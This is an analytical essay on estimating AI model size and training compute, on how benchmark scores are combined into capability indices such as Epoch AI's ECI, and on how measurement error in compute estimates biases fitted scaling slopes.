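Other forecasters start from memory capacity, which limits a model's total parameters. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic had designed its Mythos model for Google's TPUv7 chips, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each and work in groups of up to 9,216. The commenter thought this would leave room for about 10 trillion total parameters, of which 0.8 to 1.2 trillion might be active. Another commenter asked why the first had assumed that about one parameter in eight was active, when the ratio in the open model Kimi K2 is about one in 30. At that ratio, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have only about 330 billion active parameters. The estimate of total parameters is also weak, because a developer need not fill the available memory.

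### Was Mythos five times larger?

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered whether an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Claude Mythos Preview's strong results. He noted that the model cost about five times more than Anthropic's earlier models and took this as some evidence that it was about five times larger.

The inference works if Anthropic had the same margin on both models and ran its chips equally efficiently. Suppose chips accounted for 30% of the older model's price. If they accounted for 15% of the price of Mythos, which is five times as high, Mythos cost 2.5 times as much per token to serve. If they accounted for 50%, it cost more than eight times as much. So the price difference is compatible with Mythos having anything from 2.5 to 8 times as many active parameters, even before allowing for differences in hardware,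 batching or number format.

Anthropic's later pricing suggests that the true ratio was towards the low end. It sold Mythos 5, a later version, at $10 per million input tokens, only twice the price of Opus 4.6. If the two Mythos versions are similar in size, much of the original premium reflected something other than size, such as scarce capacity or a higher margin.

Even a correct size ratio would not determine the compute ratio. Training a model with five times the active parameters takes five times the compute if the developer uses the same number of tokens, and 25 times if the developer increases the tokens in proportion.

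### Knowledge probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tried to avoid these unknowns by measuring what a model has memorised. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, posted the paper in April 2026 and has since revised it heavily. Better training methods can help a smaller model reason as well as a larger one, but any model has to store facts it cannot deduce, such as the year an obscure museum opened. Earlier studies estimated storage capacity at roughly two to four bits per parameter, so the number of unrelated facts a model can recall implies a minimum size.

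The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, ranging from the capital of Norway to which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. Li first had GPT-5 write questions, but about 82% of them fell into the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can only write questions about facts it can recall. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists' publications. To get full marks on a question about a computer scientist, a model must give the person's research field and a detail that Li can verify, such as a paper or an employer, so guessing a popular field isn't enough.

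Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answered it correctly and the next smaller one did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six answered correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, because such questions were often ambiguous.

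A model's score $A$ is the average share of correct answers across the tiers. Li fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$A = 0.242 + 0.159 \log_{10} N$$

where $N$ is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line backwards:

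$$\hat N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. A score one percentage point higher or lower would change the estimate by about 16%, and a five-point difference would double or halve it.

The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the open models' scores (R² = 0.91). When Li removed each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

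For the 41 mixture-of-experts models alone, total parameters account for 67% of the variation and active parameters for 41%. This fits the idea that facts are spread across all the experts, but the support is weaker than it looks. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, pointed out that most of the open models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for active parameters to explain much of the variation. The gap was much smaller in typical prediction error, which was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active parameters in the version of the paper they examined.

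A better-supported result is that models of a given size have not become noticeably better at recalling obscure facts. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, factual-recall scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to overturn the earlier version of this finding, for instance by allowing for differences between developers, but could not. Knowledge probes therefore avoid much of the bias that algorithmic progress causes when outsiders infer compute from ordinary benchmarks.

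### The estimates for closed models

Li estimates the sizes of 97 models classed as proprietary. The table shows six of them, using the better score where Li tested a model both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
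| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5 to 5.1 trillion |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 0.3 to 3.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

GLM-5.2 provides a small check because its size is published and Li did not use it to fit the line. The estimate of its size is about a third too high, well within the interval.

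The Claude estimates are harder to believe. Without step-by-step reasoning, Opus 4.6 comes out at 1.3 trillion parameters, Opus 4.7 at 538 billion and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion. Li attributes the decline to newer models refusing to answer more often when unsure, because a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the fifth-tier questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% and scored 21.5 points lower overall. That gap corresponds to a 22-fold difference in size on Li's line. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

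The stated intervals don't fully account for this problem. Li left some open models out of the calibration because they refused questions too often or because later training had damaged their recall. Nobody can screen closed models this way without knowing their true sizes, so their size estimates probably have larger errors than those measured on the open models.

Size is also harder to estimate for the largest models because the calibration set has so few models above a trillion parameters. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores 17 points higher with step-by-step reasoning than without it, so the fitted line gives two size estimates for the same model that differ by a factor of twelve.

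### How much the scoring matters

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and this figure circulated widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis and found two problems.

Li's original scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer. Small models often guess wrongly, so their scores on the hard tiers should have been negative. The paper said Li had left them negative, but the code raised them to zero. This raised the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so a given difference in score implied a larger difference in size. The reviewers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. In a quarter of the questions about computer scientists, at least two established researchers shared the name.

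Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. For Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, the estimate went from three times too high to about a third too low. But the line fitted the open models less well after the scoring fix. Sturb and LawrenceC saw the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to such choices, and did not propose 1.5 trillion as the true size of GPT-5.5.

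Li largely agreed, saying that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across the scoring rules and calibration sets that Li listed.

The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes the question of negative scores irrelevant, and removes 89 doubtful questions. Scoring without a penalty is easier to defend because it leaves fewer settings to adjust, but data from open models can't establish that it is right for closed models. When Li varied the penalty from zero to two points per wrong answer, the fit to the open models barely changed, but the estimate for Opus 4.7, which often refuses, rose from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, and the estimate for GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, fell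 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. Forecasters should therefore treat the published interval as the minimum range of uncertainty.

Developers could also distort the results deliberately. The documentation for the test software, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), links to notes on how easily a company could game its estimate, and to a second version of the method that uses a range to allow for refusals and holds some questions back. Even if developers don't game the test, one commenter on the critique expected it to underestimate the size of future models, because developers may stop using compute to memorise obscure facts.

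For now, knowledge probes can probably distinguish a model with 100 billion total parameters from one with several trillion, but they can't determine whether Mythos was five times larger than its predecessor. Li did not estimate the size of Mythos. Li's estimate for Fable 5, which Nesov groups with Mythos, is about twice the estimate for Opus 4.6, but the two intervals overlap from 1.1 to 5.1 trillion parameters.

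### From size to compute

Training compute depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens, and a knowledge probe measures neither. Estimating compute therefore starts with converting total parameters into active ones. A model with one trillion total parameters has 125 billion active parameters if one in eight is active, and about 33 billion if one in 30 is. For the same training data, compute would differ nearly fourfold between these two cases.

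The number of tokens can matter even more. Take a model known to have exactly 100 billion active parameters:

| Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 20 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 trillion | 200 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |

Both rows are realistic. About 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for training the best dense model with a fixed amount of compute. Developers often go far beyond it because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, for example, was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter. The larger training run is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the smaller one is far below it, although the two models are the same size and would cost about the same to run.

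If an outsider fills the gap by assuming a fixed number of tokens per parameter, estimated training compute grows with the square of model size. Li's factor of 3.2 error in size, in either direction, then becomes a factor of 10 error in compute, even if the assumed ratios of tokens to parameters and of active to total parameters are exactly right.

For the same reason, outsiders can't work out how large Anthropic's models are from its statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A model with 650 billion active parameters, Nesov's original figure for the Opus 4 series, stays under that limit if Anthropic trained it on fewer than about 26 trillion tokens. That is 39 tokens per parameter, about the same ratio as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. With the revised figure of 450 billion, the maximum is 37 trillion tokens. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*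 (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that some models were well below the limit and that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Those models could have fewer parameters, fewer training tokens or both.

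## How benchmark scores are combined into a capability index

The other main variable in a scaling curve is the capability score. Outsiders can measure it more easily than compute because anyone with access to a model can test it, but no single test stays useful long enough to show a long trend.

### Why single benchmarks run out

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The table shows scores that Epoch AI collected on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for an American high-school competition) and the first three tiers of FrontierMath (much harder problems, some at research level). A dash means the data contain no score.

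| Model | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 scored close to the ceiling of GSM8K, which left later models little room to improve. On Mock AIME it was at the floor, scoring 1%, the same as Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and Epoch AI finds that most benchmarks saturate within one to three years. A curve fitted to a single benchmark would therefore show no progress while models were at the floor or after they reached the ceiling.

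### The formula

Ho and colleagues join many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same idea for a public index that it keeps up to date, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula is

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who took different exams. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the earlier method for inferring compute from scores, with capability in place of the logarithm of compute.

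Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope by comparing two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML tests whether a model can write machine-learning code for unusual datasets, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
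| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI sharply separates models with an ECI near 145, but it saturates soon above that level. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest as of November. At that level, the formula gives an expected score above 99% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML.

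### Linking models that share no test

Suppose model A takes only an easy test, model C takes only a hard test, and each scores 50%. Model B takes both tests, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. Assume for now that both tests have a slope of 1. The formula then puts a model that scores $s$ on a test $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ units (the log-odds of the score) above the test's difficulty.

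1. A's 50% has log-odds of zero, so A is level with the easy test.
2. B's 88% has log-odds of 2, so B is 2 units above the easy test and therefore 2 above A.
3. B's 12% has log-odds of −2, so the hard test is 2 units above B.
4. C is level with the hard test, and so 4 units above A.

The result also predicts scores that nobody has measured. C should get 98% on the easy test, and A should get 2% on the hard one.

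This comparison depends on B's scores. If B had scored 5% on the hard test, C would be 5 units above A instead of 4. B's scores alone are also not enough to determine whether the two tests have equal slopes. If the hard test's slope were 2, the same scores would put C only 3 units above A. A second model that takes both tests makes it possible to compare the slopes, because the gap between two models in log-odds is the test's slope times their gap in capability. If the log-odds gap is twice as large on the hard test, that test's slope is twice the easy test's. Real data are noisy, so a reliable index needs many models that took overlapping sets of tests.

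Even perfect data would not determine the scale's zero or unit, so whoever builds the index has to choose them, as Celsius and Fahrenheit did for temperature. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between capability and difficulty. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

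Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the older scale, so one older unit equals about 24 ECI points. The Llama 2 slope of 0.46 units per tenfold increase in compute becomes about 11 ECI points, and the Llama 3.1 slope of 0.28 becomes about 7. Since the zero is arbitrary, scores of 150 and 130 don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

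### The first version

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The two conventions fix two of these values, which leaves 253 to estimate.

The researchers fit the values by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty on large values because otherwise a model that scored 100% on every test it took would get an infinite capability estimate.

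For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted index accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. This is a good fit for a single number per model, although it was measured on the same data used to fit the index. The estimated difficulties of the newest benchmarks were less certain and probably too high, because few models had scored well on them.

The error bars were rather ad hoc. They showed how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, a threshold that does not correspond to any stated probability. Epoch AI later produced 90% intervals for the ECI by refitting it 500 times to resampled data.

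### The Bayesian version

In 2026 Epoch AI switched the ECI to Bayesian estimation. This method starts with a prior, a broad range of possible values for each unknown, and uses the data to work out which combinations of values are plausible. Each model's published ECI is its average across those combinations, and its 90% credible interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of its ECI values.

The new version also describes the noise in scores more carefully. Least squares treats a five-point miss the same way on every benchmark, whether the expected score is 50% or 98%. Epoch AI now assumes that actual scores follow a beta distribution, which cannot go below 0 or above 1, around the expected score $\mu$. The standard deviation is

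$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The fit estimates it separately for each benchmark. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, scores typically miss by 10 percentage points in the middle of the range but by only 4.4 points when the expected score is 95%.

Smaller noise near the ceiling does not make those scores more informative, because the curve is also much flatter there. Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve gives the approximate error in capability from a single score:

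$$\frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

With the same noise of 0.1, one ARC-AGI score determines a model's ECI to within about 2 points when the score is in the middle of the range and about 4 points when it is 95%. For WeirdML, the errors are about 5 and 11 points. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison of models as reasons for the change. Separate error bars make two models hard to compare because models that were tested on the same benchmarks share some errors. If the estimated difficulty of a shared benchmark is wrong, both scores will be off in the same direction. With a Bayesian fit, an analyst can compare the two models' capabilities within each plausible combination of parameter values and count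 how often one exceeds the other.

The two anchor models have no interval, because Epoch AI rescales every combination so that they come out at exactly 130 and 150. All other intervals describe a model's position relative to these two. The pattern was already visible in the intervals that Epoch AI computed by resampling:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 |
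| LLaMA-65B | 109.7 | 101.7 to 114.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 | 124.7 to 130.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The first LLaMA family, one of the three that Ho and colleagues used to measure the compute slope, has the most uncertain scores in this table. The intervals for its smallest and largest models overlap slightly, although the largest is clearly better. The two scores probably share some error, so the gap between them should be known more precisely than either score.

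### Why the index can go into a regression

Epoch AI fits the ECI using only benchmark scores, with no assumption about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer. Any linear trend in the ECI against time or the logarithm of compute is therefore not an artifact of the fitting procedure. If the index used model size to help rank models, it could not be used to measure how size affects capability.

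The regression becomes circular again if it includes compute figures that Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores, such as the one for GPT-4o.

### Can one number describe a model?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is evidence for a single scale. Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

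Part of that agreement arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes benchmarks with sparse data over a long period look more alike than they are. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that one number can rank this year's leading models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what a single capability index misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation. The first component has positive weights on all the main benchmarks and accounts for about half the variation. The second is borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude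 models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models before the analysis, which may have made the first component look stronger.

Ho and colleagues saw the same specialisation in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

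One dimension dominates perhaps because a single underlying ability improves performance on everything, or perhaps because developers are working on many unrelated skills at once to meet customer demand. Epoch AI takes the second component as weak evidence that developers are improving unrelated skills, since Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In that case, the index would keep rising only as long as developers kept investing in progress on each skill, and a model with far more compute but narrower training could fall below the trend line.

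Adding dimensions to a capability index lets it fit benchmark scores better but requires more assumptions. Most people solve ARC-AGI puzzles almost perfectly and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so a single scale cannot represent both. A four-axis extension of the ECI scores models and people separately on abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts held-out scores much better than a one-axis fit. But only 6% of the cells in its grid of test results are filled, too few to determine four axes. The fit therefore relies on the assumption that each new release in a model line tends to improve on the last, and by more when the releases are further apart. Even with this assumption, four of the ten runs reached a different solution for the human scores and some older models.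 Because the assumption uses release dates, any trend over time on one of these axes is also partly a result of it.

A simpler remedy is to choose an index that matches the question, such as a mathematics index for forecasting progress in mathematics. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general one. According to Epoch AI, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

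### What a straight line means

The choice of anchor models only shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it cannot turn a straight line into a curve. It also has no effect on the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in compute terms, because that rate depends on the yearly gain at fixed compute divided by the compute slope, $g/k$, and the units cancel.

The shape of the S-curve is a more serious assumption. Under the logistic curve, the step from 50% to 73% is about as large as the step from 95% to 98%, because each adds about one unit of log-odds. Under a curve based on the normal distribution, which statisticians also use and which looks almost the same on a chart, the second step is only about 70% as large as the first. If both curves fit the benchmark data equally well, there is no way to tell from the data which spacing is right. The choice of curve should have a modest effect as long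 as most models have some scores in the middle of the range, but the effect is largest for the strongest models, which score near the maximum on most of the tests.

A straight line in the index does not imply steady progress on every other measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their index predicts the logarithm of the time horizon quite well (R² = 0.85). In their fit, the usual yearly gain in the index multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so whether AI is improving steadily or explosively depends on which quantity the forecaster cares about.

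Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This is harder to explain by the choice of scale, because a slightly different S-curve would not create so sharp a break. A change in the benchmarks might create one, because the fit can separate better models from easier or steeper benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve. Test designers also aim new benchmarks at whatever current models find difficult. METR's time horizons accelerated too, by 40% in October 2024, which makes a pure artefact less likely. But the acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and Ho and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so the index could exaggerate how much faster models were improving at everything else.

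### Which tests, and how much effort

The choice of benchmarks affects the results even within a single subject. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight in the fit without adding any questions. They used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

Some scores are also inflated. Developers may report only their best results or train their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI limits selective reporting by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. These measures are less effective against models optimised for the tests, and Epoch notes some evidence that developers of open models optimise for them more than developers of closed models do. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open and closed models, which could affect forecasts that measure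 the compute slope on open models and apply it to closed ones.

Combining many tests limits how much any one of them can distort a comparison between models. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny coding model, scores 35% on GSM8K, one percentage point more than Llama 2 13B. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score is 21 points lower because it does much worse on other tests. GSM8K alone would have given a misleading comparison, whether Alibaba trained the Qwen model on similar problems or just specialised it well.

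Reasoning effort also moves the index. The same data list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with several limits on its reasoning:

| Reasoning limit | Mock AIME | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 136.2 |
| 16,000 tokens | 47% | 138.3 |
| 32,000 tokens | 53% | 139.1 |
| 64,000 tokens | 58% | 139.2 |

All four rows have the same training compute. Yet an analyst using the Llama 2 slope would expect a three-point gain in ECI to require about twice the training compute, and one using the Llama 3.1 slope would expect nearly three times. Epoch AI now publishes one score per model, based on the model's best result on each benchmark. This suits a forecaster who wants to know what the best models can do, but it leads analysts to credit training compute for gains that come partly from inference compute.

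Scores can also change after publication, because each new result alters the joint fit. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had an ECI of 134.9 in one early dataset and 140.6 in the one Epoch AI used in September 2026. That difference is larger than the gap between the scores of many successive leading models, so anyone fitting a curve should use scores from a single edition of the index.

### Anthropic's own index

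Anthropic built its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), using Epoch AI's public code. The system card (technical report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a fit to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic warns that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI, because too few tests and too few models like B in the earlier example link the internal results to the external ones. The AECI treats each configuration of a model, such as with and without step-by-step reasoning, as a separate model.

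Even with more benchmarks, most were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score had wide error bars. Anthropic found that its models had recently been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The company considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and said that another reasonable selection could have made Mythos look stronger or weaker. Outsiders cannot test this because they do not have the internal results.

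*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, reports that Anthropic originally set the scale of its internal index (AECI) by mistakenly assigning 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June release that Epoch AI uses. The two releases are about four points apart on the public index. Anthropic corrected the mistake in its system card for Opus 4.7, so a forecaster who combines AECI values from before and after the correction has to convert them to one scale first.

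## How errors in compute distort a fitted slope

When an analyst fits a line to capability scores and estimates of training compute, errors in the compute estimates don't simply average out as the number of models grows. Random errors usually flatten the line. Other kinds can flatten it, steepen it or leave its slope unchanged, so the analyst needs to know how the estimates were made as well as how far off they might be.

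### Why random error flattens the line

Suppose that every model came out at the same time, so that release date plays no part. Let $X$ be the logarithm (base 10) of a model's true training compute and $W$ the recorded estimate:

$$W = X + U$$

The error $U$ averages zero and is unrelated to the model's true compute or its score. Statisticians call this classical error. Let $V$ be the variance of $X$ across models and $E$ the variance of $U$.

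Ordinary regression divides the covariance of the score and the regressor by the variance of the regressor. With true values, this gives $kV/V = k$, the compute slope. With estimates, the covariance is still $kV$, because the errors are unrelated to the scores, but the variance of the regressor rises to $V + E$. In a large sample the fitted slope therefore tends to

$$k \times \frac{V}{V + E}$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. On a chart, the errors spread the points horizontally but not vertically, so the best-fit line is flatter. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains that the bias depends only on the size of the error relative to the true spread, so it would remain even with infinitely many observations.

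Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this problem the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates usually come out smaller than expected. In studies of how much schooling raises earnings, the shortfall is often 25% to 33%. Errors in the capability score that are unrelated to compute make the slope less precise but don't bias it, so they do less damage than errors in the compute figures.

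We can estimate $E$ from Epoch AI's confidence classes. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so a factor of 3 in either direction corresponds to a standard deviation of $\log_{10}(3)/1.645 = 0.29$ powers of ten. The table shows how much of the slope would remain if every estimate in the sample belonged to a single class.

| Class (90% range) | Standard deviation of the error | Slope kept if true compute spreads by 0.5 | Slope kept if it spreads by 1.5 |
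|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.29 | 75% | 96% |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.61 | 40% | 86% |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.91 | 23% | 73% |

The spreads are standard deviations in powers of ten. With a spread of 0.5, about two-thirds of models are within a factor of three of the typical one, which might describe the leading models of a single year. A spread of 1.5 means a factor of about 32 and requires a sample that covers many years or mixes large and small models. In a sample that mixes classes, $E$ is the average of the error variances. If half the models had exact figures and half were in the "likely" class, the fitted slope would be 57% of its true size at a spread of 0.5.

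Random error also makes a curved relationship look straighter, as Keogh and White (2014) note in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*. A forecaster looking for diminishing returns to compute could therefore miss them.

### How the lost slope ends up in the time trend

Going by the table, collecting models from many years may help by widening the true spread in compute, but only if the regression leaves out release date. Analysts who want to separate compute from algorithmic progress have to include release date, so this remedy doesn't work for them.

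When the regression includes date, it estimates the compute slope only from how far each model's compute lies above or below what is typical for its date. Growth in compute over the years no longer adds to $V$, but the errors are as large as before. For example, if frontier models are released evenly over seven and a half years, with typical compute growing 4.5-fold a year and a spread of 0.5 at any given date, their overall spread is 1.5. Errors in the "likely" class then leave 86% of the slope if date is omitted (the last column of the table), but only 40% if it is included (the column before it). *Classical Measurement Error* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, warns that for this reason even "small" error can have enormous consequences in multiple regression.

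Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, simulated data on blood pressure, age and kidney function. As they made blood pressure depend more strongly on age, the share of variation in the blood pressure readings that was genuine rather than measurement error rose from 62.5% to 98%. But with age in the regression, the estimated effect of blood pressure stayed at 62.5% of its true size.

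The missing part of the slope moves into the time trend. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the slope that survives at a given date. True compute grows by $h$ powers of ten a year, which raises scores by $kh$ a year. The fitted slope accounts for only $\lambda kh$ of this, and since the rest also rises steadily with time, regression assigns it to release date:

$$\text{fitted compute slope} = \lambda k$$

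$$\text{fitted time trend} = g + (1 - \lambda)\,kh$$

Economists call this the problem of a badly measured control variable. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) warns that adding such a variable to a regression often removes little of the bias it was meant to correct.

In an invented example, the true slope is 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, algorithms add 6 points a year, compute grows 4.5-fold a year ($h = 0.65$), and errors in compute reduce the fitted slope to 40% of its true value.

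| | Truth | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute slope | 10 | 4 |
| Time trend, points a year | 6 | 9.9 |
| Yearly gain if compute grows 4.5× | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Yearly gain if compute grows 10× | 16 | 13.9 |
| Yearly gain if compute grows 2× | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| Yearly gain if compute stops growing | 6 | 9.9 |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | 4-fold | 300-fold |

The time trend is 3.9 points a year too high, but the compute term is too low by the same amount, so the fit forecasts correctly if compute keeps growing at its old rate. If compute growth slows, the fit overestimates capabilities, and if it accelerates, the fit underestimates them.

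The yearly saving in compute, in the last row, is the most distorted figure. It equals $10^{g/k}$, and random error has raised $g$ and lowered $k$, so a 4-fold saving is estimated as a 300-fold one. A very high estimate of algorithmic progress from this kind of regression may therefore be due entirely to poor compute data.

Leaving date out of the regression doesn't solve the problem. In the seven-and-a-half-year sample, regressing on compute alone would give a slope of 18 with perfect data and about 16 with errors. The errors lower the slope only a little, but both estimates are well above the true value of 10 because they include years of algorithmic progress.

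### Best guesses

In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the estimate, rather than the estimates scattering around the true value as in the cases so far. Stram, Preston and colleagues (2015), in *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses*, give the example of contaminated islands after a nuclear accident. Researchers know the average radiation dose on each island but not each person's dose, so they assign everyone the island's average. Individual doses then lie above and below the assigned value.

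Berkson error doesn't bias a straight line. If the true value averages $W$ among all models with recorded value $W$, then

$$\text{average score} = a + k \times (\text{average } X \text{ given } W) = a + kW$$

and the slope is still $k$, though less precise. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, show that the same holds whenever the recorded values are optimal predictions from the available information. They had surveys in mind. A respondent who doesn't know the exact answer may give a best estimate instead.

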